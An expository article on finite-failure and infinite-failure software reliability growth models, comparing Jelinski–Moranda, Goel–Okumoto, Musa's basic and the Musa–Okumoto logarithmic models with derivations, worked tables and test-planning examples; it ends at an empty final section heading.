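# Finite-failure and infinite-failure models of software reliability growth

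## What reliability growth models describe

Software reliability is the probability that a program will run without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Software reliability growth models describe how that probability improves as people test a program and repair the faults they find. Engineers use these models, with the record of failures so far, to forecast how often the program will fail after release or how much more testing it needs to reach an acceptable failure rate. The models date from the early 1970s and are based on failure records from commercial, military and space systems, among others.

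Software reliability growth models divide into two families. In finite-failure models, testing can reveal only a limited number of failures, and a long enough test reveals nearly all of them. In infinite-failure models, the expected number of failures keeps rising without limit, but at a slowing rate. Developers of trained AI models also test, find failures and retrain, but it is unclear whether those failures would run out too. A trained model has no faulty line of code to point to, so it is hard to say what counts as one fault or whether the number of faults is finite.

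A finite-failure model can forecast the total number of failures a system will ever have. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, apply one to a system that had failed 98 times in 11.03 hours of processor time. The model estimated a total of 105 failures, with 95 percent confidence limits of 101 and 115, and estimated that the system would reach its release target after about five more failures and five more hours. An infinite-failure model could also have estimated when the system would reach the target, but it could not have given a total because it sets no limit on the number of failures.

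### Faults and failures

A failure is an event in which the running system does something it should not. A fault is the defect that causes failures and that a repair is meant to remove. Suppose a payroll program calculates an average daily wage by dividing pay by days worked, but does not check for employees who worked no days. The missing check is the fault. Each crash on such an employee is a failure, so three of them in one month's payroll can produce three failures from a single fault. If everybody worked at least one day, the fault goes unnoticed. Musa and Ackerman also count a correct answer as a failure if it arrives later than the requirements allow.

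Testers observe failures and have to infer faults from them. To make the failure and fault counts match, most models assume perfect repair, in which a repair removes the fault immediately and adds no others. Each fault then produces exactly one failure. Where repairs take time, analysts can get the same effect by ignoring repeat failures from known faults. Karanta (2006), in *Methods and problems of software reliability estimation*, a review for the Finnish research centre VTT, notes that perfect repair has drawn considerable criticism. The alternative is imperfect debugging, in which a repair sometimes leaves the fault in place or adds a new one. Tian (2023) points out in *Software Reliability and Safety* that reliability can still grow under imperfect debugging, provided that repairs remove more faults than they introduce.

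### Execution time and the operational profile

A failure rate has to be measured over some unit of time. The earliest software models used calendar time, which doesn't show whether a program failed less this week because it has improved or because the testers were on holiday. In 1975 John Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, proposed using execution time instead. Execution time, written t here, is the time the program spends running, which is the only time it can fail. Lyu (2002) reports in *Software Reliability Theory* that the change simplified the models and improved their predictions. Where processor time cannot be measured, a count of transactions or test cases can often replace it.

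Running time alone is not enough to predict failures, because one kind of use can cause many more failures per hour than another. The operational profile is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur in use. Together with the code, it determines the per-fault rate, φ, which is how often a particular fault would cause failures if it were left in place. If the payroll program handles 2,000 records per hour of execution and one record in a thousand shows no days worked, φ for the missing check is two failures an hour. At a firm with many seasonal workers, where the share is one in a hundred, the same program would have a φ of twenty. A forecast from test data therefore applies in the field only if the testers chose their inputs roughly as users will.

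If nobody repairs the program and its faults act independently, its overall failure rate is the sum of the per-fault rates, and removing a fault subtracts its φ from the sum. Independence is an approximation. Lyu cites a study by Musa of 15 projects that found no significant correlation between failures. But Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, mentions experiments at a NASA laboratory in which a program with two faults could fail at a higher rate than the sum of their separate rates.

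### Counting failures

Lyu gives a sample record of 24 failures over 72 hours. In successive eight-hour periods, the testers saw 4, 4, 3, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 failures. The first failure came after half an hour, and the last came 10.7 hours after the one before it. Plotted against time, the running total rises in steps, steeply at first, and then flattens.

Three quantities describe such a record:

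- M(t), the cumulative count, is the number of failures that have actually occurred by time t. It is random: a second test of the same program with different inputs would give a different staircase.
- μ(t), the mean value function, is the expected number of failures by time t, the average of M(t) over many imagined tests.
- λ(t), the failure intensity, is the expected number of failures per unit of time at time t. It is the derivative of μ(t), so it gives the slope of the curve.

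Reliability growth means the failure intensity λ(t) is falling. In Lyu's record, the observed rate falls from 0.5 failures an hour over the first 16 hours to 0.125 over the last 24.

It may seem odd to treat failures as random when a program does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state. The randomness lies in what people do not know: where the programmers left faults, and which input will come next. Most of the models express it through a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, a process of random events whose counts in separate intervals are independent and whose rate changes with time. Under such a process, the number of failures between times t₁ and t₂ follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = μ(t₂) − μ(t₁), so that

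P(x failures) = mˣ e⁻ᵐ / x!

The choice of μ(t) determines every probability in the model. If the expected number of failures in the next eight hours is one, the probability of seeing none is e⁻¹, or 37 percent, so eight hours without a failure is very weak evidence that the failures are running out.

### Whether μ(t) has a limit

In a finite-failure model, μ(t) approaches a limit as t grows, while in an infinite-failure model it grows without limit. λ(t) can fall in either kind of model. If a program's expected failures in successive weeks are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 2. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, although it takes more than 12,000 weeks, or about 237 years, to pass 10.

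This division is one of five attributes by which Musa and Okumoto (1983), in *Software Reliability Models*, classify the field:

- time domain: calendar time or execution time;
- category: whether the number of failures expected in infinite time is finite or infinite;
- type: the probability distribution of the number of failures by time t, most often Poisson or binomial;
- class, for finite models only: the form of the failure intensity as a function of time;
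- family, for infinite models only: the form of the failure intensity as a function of the expected number of failures so far.

A model's category (finite or infinite failure) is easy to confuse with its type (such as binomial or Poisson). A binomial-type model has a fixed number of faults, N, each counted once, so the count can never exceed N and the model is always in the finite-failure category. A Poisson-type model can be in either category, depending on its μ(t).

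A finite-failure model of Poisson type has a finite expected number of failures but no upper limit on the actual number. If its μ(t) levels off at 100, the number of failures that would ever occur follows a Poisson distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and exceeds 120 about 2 percent of the time. But a program that is already written has a fixed set of faults. Miller distinguishes two ways of repeating the experiment. One can debug the same program again from the start, in which case the initial faults stay the same, or have other programmers write a new program to the same specification, in which case the number of faults varies. The Poisson total fits the second kind of repetition. For a single existing program, it is best read as uncertainty about which of the possible programs one has.

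### From 1972 to 1984

Jelinski and Moranda (1972), in *Software reliability Research*, introduced the first software reliability growth model, which Martin Shooman reached independently in the same year. In it, a program starts with a fixed number of faults that contribute equally to the failure rate, and each repair lowers that rate by the same amount. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, kept the expected number of failures finite but used a nonhomogeneous Poisson process whose intensity declines smoothly instead of in steps. Models with no limit on the expected number of failures already existed, including the power-law model that Larry Crow published in 1974, following earlier work by J. T. Duane. Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability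 Measurement*, introduced the infinite-failure model that became standard for software. In it, early repairs reduce the failure rate more than late ones, and the expected number of failures grows as a logarithm of execution time. A year later, Miller showed that all of these models can be derived from one construction, in which each fault has its own failure rate and is removed when it first causes a failure.

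### Three claims that are often run together

The name "infinite-failure model" makes it easy to slide between three claims:

- The program contains infinitely many faults.
- The expected number of failures has no limit.
- Discovery shows no end within any test that one could run.

They concern different things (the program, the function μ(t) and the record of a test) and they can come apart.

A program with a single fault can have an unlimited μ(t) if nobody repairs the fault. Musa and Ackerman give the example of software permanently installed in a computer terminal. Neither the code nor its use changes, so μ(t) rises in a straight line indefinitely. Repairs that keep adding faults could have a similar effect. Perfect repair removes each fault after its first failure and adds no new ones. Each fault then causes at most one failure, so μ(t) can grow without limit only if the number of faults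 is infinite.

Miller allows an infinite model to be read either as a description of physical reality or as a convenient approximation when the number of faults is large but finite. The first reading is hard to take literally for a program of finite length, but using the mathematics does not require it. The per-fault rates must add up to a finite sum, because otherwise the model produces infinitely many failures in the first instant. Rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on per hour meet this condition and give a program that starts out failing about once an hour. All but a few of its faults are so rare that no tester will ever meet them, so the difference between infinitely many faults and very many has little practical importance.

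The claim about what testers observe is only loosely related to the other two. If a program has a million rare faults, μ(t) levels off, but testers could still find new faults every week for their whole careers. If the expected number of failures per week instead follows the series 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, μ(t) grows without limit, but after twenty years testers would expect less than one failure every thousand weeks, and most people would conclude that the failures had run out.

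A short test may not be enough to choose between a finite and an infinite model. Lyu's specimen record contains 24 failure times from a test stopped at hour 72. Analysts usually fit models to such data by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values under which the observed data would have been most probable. Fitted this way, Goel and Okumoto's finite model levels off at about 31 failures, and Musa and Okumoto's infinite model stays within one failure of it throughout the 72 hours. By hour 720, the infinite model has passed 60 failures and is still rising, while the finite model remains at about 31.

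## Models with a fixed stock of faults

Jelinski and Moranda devised their 1972 model of a fixed stock of equal faults while working at the McDonnell Douglas Astronautics Company. Farr (1983) reports in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation* that they developed it for the Navy's tactical data system and for modules of the Apollo software.

### Jelinski and Moranda's model

The model has two unknown constants: N, the number of faults when testing begins, and φ, the per-fault rate. Jelinski and Moranda assumed that:

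- all N faults have the same φ;
- the faults cause failures independently of one another;
- repair is perfect;
- the operational profile stays the same.

If nobody repairs the faults, each one causes failures at random at a constant rate φ, and the probability that it has caused none by time t is e^(−φt). The time to its first failure therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/φ. This distribution is memoryless, so a fault that has caused no failures in a hundred hours is no more likely to cause one in the next hour than it was in the first.

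Miller gives a reason to expect exponential times to failure in programs that process one input after another. If the payroll program's records arrive in random order, the number of records up to the first crash follows a geometric distribution, which is almost exponential when the records that cause a crash are rare.

Under perfect repair only each fault's first failure occurs, so the failure times of the program are the N separate waits, sorted from shortest to longest, which is how Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, derives the model. After i failures, N − i faults remain, each with rate φ, so

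failure rate after i failures = φ(N − i)

The failure rate is constant between failures and drops by φ after each one. The expected wait for the next failure is 1/(φ(N − i)), so the waits get longer on average. With 100 faults and φ = 0.01 per hour, testers wait an average of one hour for the first failure, two hours for the fifty-first and a hundred hours for the last. Finding all 100 faults takes about 519 hours on average, and the last ten account for 293 of them.

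The mean value function follows from the same exponential wait. By time t, each fault has caused its failure with probability 1 − e^(−φt), so

μ(t) = N(1 − e^(−φt))

Its derivative, λ(t) = Nφe^(−φt), is a smooth curve because it averages over all the staircases that could have occurred.

In Shooman's model of the same year, the failure rate is proportional to the number of remaining faults per machine instruction. Farr shows that the two models are the same. The length of the program is constant, so dividing by it only changes the scale of φ.

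### Goel and Okumoto's model

Goel and Okumoto started from the expected count instead of from individual faults. In their nonhomogeneous Poisson process, the expected number of failures in a short interval is proportional to the expected number of faults not yet found. If a is the expected total, this means

dμ/dt = φ(a − μ)

The quantity a − μ is the expected number of undiscovered faults. It starts at a and shrinks at the proportional rate φ, like a radioactive substance, so it equals ae^(−φt) at time t. Rearranging gives

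μ(t) = a(1 − e^(−φt))

This is Jelinski and Moranda's curve with a in place of N. The reason is that Goel and Okumoto's model is Jelinski and Moranda's with a random number of faults, as Miller shows. Let N follow a Poisson distribution with mean a, and let p = 1 − e^(−φt) be the probability that testers have found a given fault by time t. Adding up over every possible number of faults n gives

P(x failures by time t) = Σₙ [aⁿ e⁻ᵃ / n!] × [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ = (ap)ˣ e⁻ᵃᵖ / x!

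This is a Poisson distribution with mean ap, which is μ(t). The counts in separate intervals are also independent, because each fault falls into an interval at random, and sorting a Poisson number of items into bins at random gives independent Poisson counts.

The two models have equivalent mean value functions, and Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, calls the models themselves mathematically equivalent, but they give different results for the same failure record. For example, if N = a = 100 and φ = 0.01 per hour, the expected number of failures by hour 100 is 63. If testers have seen 80 by then, 20 faults remain in Jelinski and Moranda's model and the failure rate is 0.20 an hour. In Goel and Okumoto's model, the expected number of remaining faults is still 37 and the rate is still 0.37 an hour, because the unusually large number of failures suggests that the program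 had more faults than average to begin with, which exactly offsets the extra repairs.

A period without failures also affects the models differently. When N is known, such a period gives no information about how many faults remain, so Jelinski and Moranda's failure rate stays constant until the next repair. Goel and Okumoto's rate falls throughout the period, because a long run without failures makes it more likely that the program had few faults to begin with. In practice, analysts know neither the number of faults nor φ and re-estimate both as failures arrive, so the forecasts differ less than in this example.

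### Musa's basic execution time model

Musa's basic execution time model has the same curve, with t measured in processor time. Karanta describes it as perhaps the most popular software reliability model.

Musa added a way to estimate φ before anyone has run the program. As Pai explains, Musa multiplied the number of passes the machine could make through the code per hour, executing each instruction once per pass, by the average number of failures that a remaining fault causes in one pass. If the machine could make 100,000 passes an hour and a fault causes one failure in ten million passes, φ is 0.01 per hour. Musa also included a factor for the number of faults removed per failure, which equals one under perfect repair.

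Karanta reports that Musa recommended the basic model over the logarithmic one for forecasts made before any failure data exist, for programs that are still changing substantially, and for judging the effect of a new development method.

The basic model can also convert execution time into calendar time, which managers need to plan a release date. Musa assumed that testing uses a fixed amount of staff and computer time per hour of execution, plus a fixed amount per failure. An hour of execution early in the test, when failures are frequent, can therefore take much more calendar time than an hour near the end.

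### A program with an expected 100 faults

With a = 100 and φ = 0.01 per hour, Goel and Okumoto's model gives these figures:

| Execution time (hours) | Expected failures so far, μ(t) | Failure intensity, λ(t), per hour | Expected failures still to come | Probability of no further failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | practically zero |
| 100 | 63.2 | 0.37 | 36.8 | practically zero |
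| 300 | 95.0 | 0.050 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 500 | 99.3 | 0.0067 | 0.67 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 99.995 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 | 99.5% |

The intensity halves every 69 hours. Since λ = φ(a − μ), it also falls by 0.01 for every expected failure, so a plot of intensity against expected failures is a straight line that reaches zero at 100.

A manager can use the same relation to estimate how much testing is left. Reducing the intensity from λ₁ to a target λ₂ is expected to take (λ₁ − λ₂)/φ more failures and ln(λ₁/λ₂)/φ more hours. At hour 100, a target of 0.05 failures an hour is about 32 failures and 200 hours away. Reducing the intensity by another factor of ten would take a further 230 hours, with only four or five failures over that time.

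### The chance that no further failure occurs

The last column of the table implies that the mean time to the next failure is infinite. At hour 500, the expected number of failures still to come is 0.67, so the Poisson probability that none will come is e^(−0.67), or 51 percent. If none comes, the wait is infinite, and an average that includes an infinite wait with any positive probability is itself infinite. This is true even at hour 0, when the chance of a fault-free program is e^(−100).

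In every finite-failure model based on a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, there is some chance that no further failure will occur, so the mean time to the next failure is infinite. *Are Infinite-Failure NHPP-Based Software Reliability Models Useful?* (2022) notes that this sometimes makes reliability engineers uncomfortable, since mean time between failures, one of their standard measures, has no useful meaning in such a model. Jelinski and Moranda's model with a known N avoids the problem as long as one fault remains, because another failure is then certain and the mean wait is finite.

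A model can be right even if it gives an infinite mean wait for the next failure. A program without faults never fails, so if there is a real chance that testers have such a program, the mean should be infinite. They can instead report, for example, the probability of surviving a stated period. At hour 500, the example program has a 65 percent chance of running for another 100 hours without failure. The reciprocal of the intensity at that point, 148 hours, is not the mean wait, because the intensity keeps falling. Even the median wait is infinite, since the chance of no further failure is above one half.

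The more serious difficulty is that the model's probability that no faults remain rises too quickly, reaching 99.5 percent by hour 1,000. A thousand hours of testing could not establish this directly, because a fault that causes one failure in 10,000 hours would probably have gone unnoticed, and the model excludes such faults only by assumption.

### How well the assumptions hold

The stock of faults is fixed only if the program is finished. Farr notes that the basic model cannot handle a program that people are still writing, and describes two extensions by Jelinski and Moranda for that case. One multiplies the failure rate by the fraction of the program completed. The other replaces N with the number of lines written times a constant number of faults per line. Farr doubts the first because a manager seldom knows how long the final program will be, and the second because faults per line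 should fall as programmers gain experience and rise when new people join the team.

Whether waiting times are exponential depends on how inputs arrive. Karanta points out that the conditions that trigger a fault tend to cluster, so one that has just occurred is likely to recur soon. Perfect repair reduces this problem, because only the first failure from each fault counts. Miller finds that the exponential distribution is a good approximation for some kinds of correlated input, including sequences that wander at random through the possible inputs. The approximation can fail when the inputs change in a planned way. If testers spend one week on wages and the next on tax, no fault in the code for tax can appear in the first week, and the failure intensity may jump in the second.

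Jelinski and Moranda also treated all faults as equally serious. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, but it limits the forecast's usefulness, since a misspelled word in a report counts as much as a crash. Farr suggests sorting failures by severity and fitting a separate model to each class. Each model is then fitted to fewer failures, and the critical class may have hardly any. He also finds it hard to imagine a process in which every repair is perfect.

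The assumption that every fault has the same failure rate is the hardest to defend. In the payroll program, the missing check causes two failures an hour. Suppose another fault affects one record in ten million. At 2,000 records an hour, it causes one failure every 5,000 hours. Repairing the missing check reduces the failure rate 10,000 times as much as repairing the rare fault, but in the model both repairs reduce it by the same amount.

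Measurements support the objection. Miller cites experiments by Nagel, who took two programs written to the same specification and put each through 50 separate debugging runs. The faults' estimated rates formed a roughly geometric series, each a constant fraction of the one before. Miller also cites a study by Adams reporting that, at IBM, the number of faults with a given rate varied as an inverse power of that rate.

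Assuming equal rates when the rates differ makes the model too optimistic. For a given number of faults and a given initial failure rate, testers find faults fastest on average when all the rates are equal. Suppose that 50 of the 100 faults have φ = 0.019 per hour and the other 50 have φ = 0.001. The average is still 0.01, and the program still starts by failing once an hour. But after 500 hours the expected number of faults found is about 70 instead of 99, and the failure intensity is 0.030 an hour, more than four times what the equal-rate model gives.

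### Criticism and defence

In *Theories of Software Reliability*, Littlewood (1980) judged the assumptions behind the early fault-counting models to be deficient. He saw the existing theories as only a first step.

The forecasts were often poor too, though not obviously because of the assumptions. Littlewood and Sofer thought that much of the trouble came from maximum likelihood estimation, and proposed a Bayesian version of Jelinski and Moranda's model, which combines the failure data with a prior distribution for the unknown constants. *A Bayesian modification to the Jelinski-Moranda software reliability growth model* reports that this version sometimes improved on the original, but that both tended to be optimistic, probably because of an implausible assumption they share. One would also expect such optimism if the real rates were unequal.

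Spreij accepts that conclusions from the model have limited application, but he defends it as simple and as a useful source of basic ideas about a program's reliability, provided people keep its limits in mind. His defence is reasonable for rough planning over a short period. Suppose an analyst observes the program with two kinds of fault for 100 hours and chooses an equal-rate curve that matches its initial failure rate and its expected count of 47 failures. The forecast from this curve is about 8 failures in the next 100 hours, while the true expected number is 11. That is close enough for scheduling repair staff, but the curve levels off at 57 faults, although the program has 100.

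## The Musa–Okumoto logarithmic model

In the logarithmic model that Musa and Okumoto published in 1984, each repair lowers the failure rate by the same proportion, rather than by the same amount as in Jelinski and Moranda's model. If each repair lowers the rate by 1 percent, the hundredth repair reduces it by less than the first did, because the rate is already lower.

### Deriving the curve

The model is a nonhomogeneous Poisson process with one further assumption, that failure intensity falls exponentially with the expected number of failures so far:

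λ = λ₀e^(−θμ)

Here λ₀ is the failure intensity when testing begins, and θ is a positive constant that sets how quickly the intensity falls. The formula uses the expected number of failures rather than the actual count because, in a Poisson process, past failures cannot change the rate of later ones.

Since λ is the derivative of μ, the assumption is a differential equation:

dμ/dt = λ₀e^(−θμ)

Multiplying both sides by e^(θμ) gives

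e^(θμ) dμ/dt = λ₀

The left side is the derivative of e^(θμ)/θ, so that quantity grows by λ₀ in every unit of time. At the start μ is zero and the quantity equals 1/θ. At time t, therefore,

e^(θμ)/θ = 1/θ + λ₀t

Multiplying by θ and taking logarithms gives the mean value function, and putting e^(θμ) = 1 + λ₀θt back into the original assumption gives the intensity:

μ(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt)

λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt)

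A logarithm grows without limit, so this is an infinite-failure model. The same conclusion follows without solving the equation, because if μ levelled off at, say, 500, λ would never drop below λ₀e^(−500θ), and failures at even that low rate would eventually take the expected count past 500.

The same curve also arises when faults have certain mixtures of unequal failure rates, or when repairs return the program to service without changing its failure rate.

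### What λ₀ and θ mean

Musa and Ackerman note that λ₀ means the same in this model as in Musa's basic model, although fitting the two models to the same data usually gives different values for it. The other constant, θ, is roughly the fraction by which each failure and its repair reduce the failure intensity. If θ is 0.0135, each expected failure lowers the intensity by about 1.3 percent, and halving the intensity takes about 51 failures, whatever its starting value.

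The effect of testing time is easiest to see in the reciprocal of the intensity:

1/λ(t) = 1/λ₀ + θt

Each hour of testing adds θ hours to the reciprocal of the failure intensity, which is roughly the average gap between failures. With θ = 0.0135, an hour of testing lengthens the gap by 49 seconds. After a long test, θt is much larger than 1/λ₀, so the starting rate λ₀ hardly affects the current intensity. Doubling λ₀ from one failure an hour to two raises the intensity at hour 500 only from 0.129 to 0.138 failures an hour.

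Neither constant gives the number of faults in the program. In *Software Reliability Growth*, Malaiya (2020) uses the finite model to plan a test of 10,000 lines of C before anyone has run them. Assuming 25 faults per thousand lines, he calculates that removing 90% of the faults will take 2,056 seconds of processor time. He finds no comparably simple meaning for the parameters of the logarithmic model, though he and his colleague Denton have proposed an interpretation. This fits Musa's preference for the basic model when there are no failure data yet.

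### Why early repairs matter more

The case for the model starts from the fact that some operations occur constantly and others almost never. Faults in the common operations cause failures sooner, so programmers repair them first. Early repairs therefore reduce the failure rate more than later ones, which remove faults that were causing few failures.

Malaiya reproduces an operational profile from Musa that shows how uneven use can be. It describes a program that handles incoming calls at an office telephone exchange. One kind of voice call makes up 18 percent of operations, while recovery from a failure makes up one in a million. Suppose the code for each contains a fault that causes a failure on one use in a hundred. The voice-call fault then causes a failure about once in 560 operations, and the recovery fault once in 100 million. Testers who choose cases according to the profile will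 trigger the first fault almost immediately and may never trigger the second.

Musa and Ackerman therefore recommend the logarithmic model where the operational profile is highly nonuniform. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but uneven use alone does not make per-fault rates unequal, because each fault's rate also depends on how many inputs trigger it, as Lyu points out. In the telephone program, a fault that spoils every recovery has the same rate per operation as one that spoils one in 180,000 of those voice calls. Differences in use and in the number of triggering inputs could cancel out across a whole program, but that would be a remarkable coincidence.

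The assumption has some experimental support. If λ = λ₀e^(−θμ), the logarithm of the failure rate should fall in a straight line as repairs accumulate. *Software reliability* describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly debugged programs with independently generated inputs. They found very nearly such a line, although the rates for individual faults varied widely. But the line covers only the faults they corrected. It cannot continue indefinitely if a program has a finite number of faults, because perfectly repairing the last one reduces the failure rate to zero and its logarithm to minus infinity.

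Lyu shows that the finite curve is a first-order approximation to the mean value function of any program with a finite number of faults, and suggests that this partly explains its success in practice. The first correction to the curve, relative to the number of faults it predicts are still undiscovered, grows with the variance of the per-fault rates and with the square of the elapsed time. The approximation therefore tends to get worse during the long later part of a test, when failures are rare and managers are deciding whether to stop.

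### The two curves compared

Take λ₀ = 1 failure per hour and θ = 0.0135. The logarithmic model then starts at the same failure intensity as the finite model with an expected 100 faults and φ = 0.01 per hour, and has the same expected count at hour 100:

| Execution time (hours) | Expected failures, finite model | Expected failures, logarithmic model | Intensity per hour, finite model | Intensity per hour, logarithmic model |
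|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 63 | 63 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 300 | 95 | 120 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 99 | 152 | 0.0067 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 198 | 0.000045 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 364 | practically zero | 0.0074 |

During the first 100 hours, the two models' expected counts differ by at most about 1.2 failures. This is far less than the random variation in a single test, since a Poisson count with mean 63 has a standard deviation of about 8. By hour 500, the logarithmic model's expected count is about 50% higher than the finite model's, and its intensity is about 19 times as high.

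The finite model's intensity halves every 69 hours. In the logarithmic model, the first halving takes 74 hours, the next 148 and the one after that 296. The curves diverge because each halving in the logarithmic model takes twice as much testing as the last, even though only 51 failures occur during each one.

The models differ even more in the probability of uninterrupted operation. At hour 500, the finite model gives a 65 percent chance that the program will run another 100 hours without failure. The logarithmic model gives 12 expected failures in that time, and about a seven-in-a-million chance of none.

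The logarithmic model also has a finite mean time to the next failure if θ is less than one, as it is in any realistic case. The mean is 1/(λ(1 − θ)), where λ is the current intensity, and comes to 7.9 hours at hour 500. In the finite Poisson models, this mean is not finite. An engineer may therefore find the logarithmic model more convenient, but the convenience depends on assuming that another failure is certain.

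### Planning how much testing remains

A manager who wants to reduce the failure intensity from λ₁ to λ₂ can read the cost directly from the model. The assumption λ = λ₀e^(−θμ) implies that λ₁/λ₂ = e^(θΔμ), where Δμ is the number of further failures to expect. Taking logarithms gives

further failures = (1/θ) ln(λ₁/λ₂)

The reciprocal of the intensity rises by θ per hour, so

further time = (1/θ)(1/λ₂ − 1/λ₁)

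Each tenfold reduction in failure intensity takes the same number of hours in the finite model. In the logarithmic model, it takes the same number of failures but ten times as many hours as the previous reduction.

Suppose the manager in the example wants to reduce the failure intensity from its level at hour 100 to 0.05 failures an hour. The finite model predicts that this will take 32 more failures and 200 more hours, while the logarithmic model predicts 159 more failures and 1,307 more hours. Reducing the intensity by another factor of ten, to 0.005 failures an hour, would take a further 230 hours in the finite model and about 13,300 in the logarithmic one.

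The gap also appears in real data. Malaiya reports a test with 104 failures in 12 hours of processor time, 27 of them in the first hour. Using the finite model, he calculates that reaching the target of one failure per hour will take 15.7 hours in total, less than four more hours of testing. The logarithmic model, fitted to the same hourly counts by maximum likelihood, predicts a total of about 41 hours, with about 49 more failures before the target is reached. Malaiya treats 15.7 hours as a lower estimate because, in his experience, the finite model tends to underestimate the total number of faults and overestimate the rate of finding them. The seven failures in the twelfth hour, the most since the sixth, also suggest that his caution is justified.

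The choice of model affects the target failure intensity as well as the schedule. Musa and Ackerman advise managers to choose the intensity that minimises the combined cost of testing and of failures in use. Suppose an hour of testing costs $100, a failure in use costs $1,000, and the program will run unrepaired for a total of 100,000 hours across all its installations. Leaving aside the cost of repairs during testing, the cheapest stopping point in the finite model is 0.0001 failures an hour, reached after 921 hours of testing. In the logarithmic model it is 0.0086 failures an hour, reached after about 8,500 hours. Much more testing is worthwhile under the logarithmic model, but the resulting program is much less reliable, because further improvements would cost more than they save.

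A manager who planned on the finite curve would have some warning if the logarithmic one were correct. At hour 921, testers would still be seeing about seven failures every hundred hours, when the plan allowed for one every ten thousand hours. But the manager would have no budget for the other 7,600 hours.

### The geometric model and the power law

Moranda had already used the idea of an equal proportional improvement in the 1970s, in his geometric model. The failure rate in this model is constant between failures and drops by a fixed proportion at each one, so that

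failure rate before the i-th failure = Dkⁱ⁻¹

where D is the initial rate and k is a number between zero and one. Tian notes its close relation to the logarithmic model. It stands to that model much as Jelinski and Moranda's stands to Goel and Okumoto's, with a staircase in place of a smooth curve. If D = 1 per hour and k = e^(−0.0135), the first 100 failures take 210 hours on average, and the logarithmic curve reaches an expected count of 100 at hour 212. Karanta gives a mean value function for the geometric model that is the same as the logarithmic one except for an extra factor of 1/k beside t, which here is 1.014.

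Like their finite counterparts, the geometric and logarithmic models give different failure rates when a test produces an unexpected number of failures. If testers have seen 80 failures by hour 100 instead of the expected 63, the geometric model gives a rate of 0.34 an hour, because the 17 extra repairs lower it, while the logarithmic model still gives 0.43.

Tian also lists a hybrid version that adds a constant to the geometric rate. The failure rate then approaches this constant instead of zero, so after a certain point more testing barely lowers it. The expected number of failures eventually grows linearly.

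In the power-law model of Duane and Crow,

μ(t) = αt^β

with β between zero and one if reliability is improving. Karanta notes that Crow added the assumption of a nonhomogeneous Poisson process to Duane's power law of 1964, and that α and β have no physical interpretation. The intensity, αβt^(β−1), is infinite at the instant testing begins, so the model has nothing corresponding to λ₀.

With α = 6.3 and β = 0.5, the power law also gives 63 failures at hour 100. At hour 1,000 it gives 199, within about one failure of the logarithmic model. The two separate only much later, and at hour 10,000 the power law gives 630 failures while the logarithmic model gives 364. Doubling the number of failures found always halves the intensity on this power-law curve. On the logarithmic curve, going from 100 to 200 failures divides the intensity by about 4, and going from 200 to 400 divides it by about 15.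 The logarithmic model is therefore more optimistic about very long tests, although its expected number of failures also grows without limit.

A model's mean value function usually matters more than the finer details of its probabilities. Lyu gives the example of Musa and Okumoto's 1984 analysis of an earlier model by Littlewood and Verrall. In that model, each repair may make the program better or worse, so the failure rate after a repair is random. To analyse the model, Musa and Okumoto replaced it with a nonhomogeneous Poisson process that had a suitable mean value function.

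### Telephone switches and weapon systems

Bell Laboratories applied the logarithmic model to AT&T's electronic telephone switches, which had several million lines of source code and needed extreme reliability. *Using Software Reliability Models to Predict Field Failure Rates* (1988) describes research on applying the model to the switches' early period in the field. The purpose was to judge whether software was ready to deploy and to plan the staff needed to handle customers' problems afterwards.

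Such a forecast needs the growth curve only if programmers continue to repair the software after release. If they don't, Musa and Ackerman advise using a constant failure intensity. The intensity may also drop when the software moves from the laboratory to the field, because testers often avoid repeating similar cases to find faults faster. In Musa and Ackerman's example, this makes failures twice as frequent per hour in testing as in operation, so the analyst must halve the measured intensity to forecast intensity in the field.

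In the early 1990s, the US Air Force's operational tests of new weapon systems measured hardware reliability but had no equivalent measure for software. To fill this gap, Stanko (1991), in *A Standardized Software Reliability Measurement Methodology*, reviewed the published models, judging them on predictive validity, the quality of their assumptions and five other criteria. He selected Musa's execution time model and the logarithmic model, and compared their calculated failure counts with the actual ones in five sets of Air Force test data. Choosing one finite-failure and one infinite-failure model was prudent because a planner can then see how much a forecast depends on which type is used.

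### Whether "infinite" is the right word

Malaiya objects only to calling the logarithmic model an "infinite-faults" model, and he rates the model itself the most accurate in his own comparison. He argues that people apply it only while μ(t) is below the program's initial number of faults, and that this condition is practically always satisfied. The value the formula would give after a million years of testing is therefore irrelevant to its use.

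Malaiya is right about the name, but whether his condition holds depends heavily on the number of faults. With λ₀ = 1 and θ = 0.0135, the logarithmic curve reaches 100 failures after 212 hours of continuous execution, 200 after 1,028 hours, 500 after about seven years and 1,000 after about 6,000 years. The condition is therefore as harmless as he suggests for a large program with thousands of faults, but it could fail within an ordinary test of a small one.

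Under perfect repair, the model can also go wrong well before μ(t) reaches the number of faults. Suppose the program has 100 faults and testers have found 90. If the logarithmic model then gives an intensity of 0.30 failures an hour, the ten remaining faults would need an average rate of 0.03 each, compared with 0.01 for the original hundred. Testers would have to have found the faults that cause failures less often first, whereas the reason for adopting the model is that they tend to find the more frequent ones first. If the program has 1,000 faults, the contradiction does not arise until almost all of them are gone.

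To check the condition, an analyst needs to know roughly how many faults the program had at the start, but the logarithmic model does not estimate that number.

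## How a finite program can look inexhaustible

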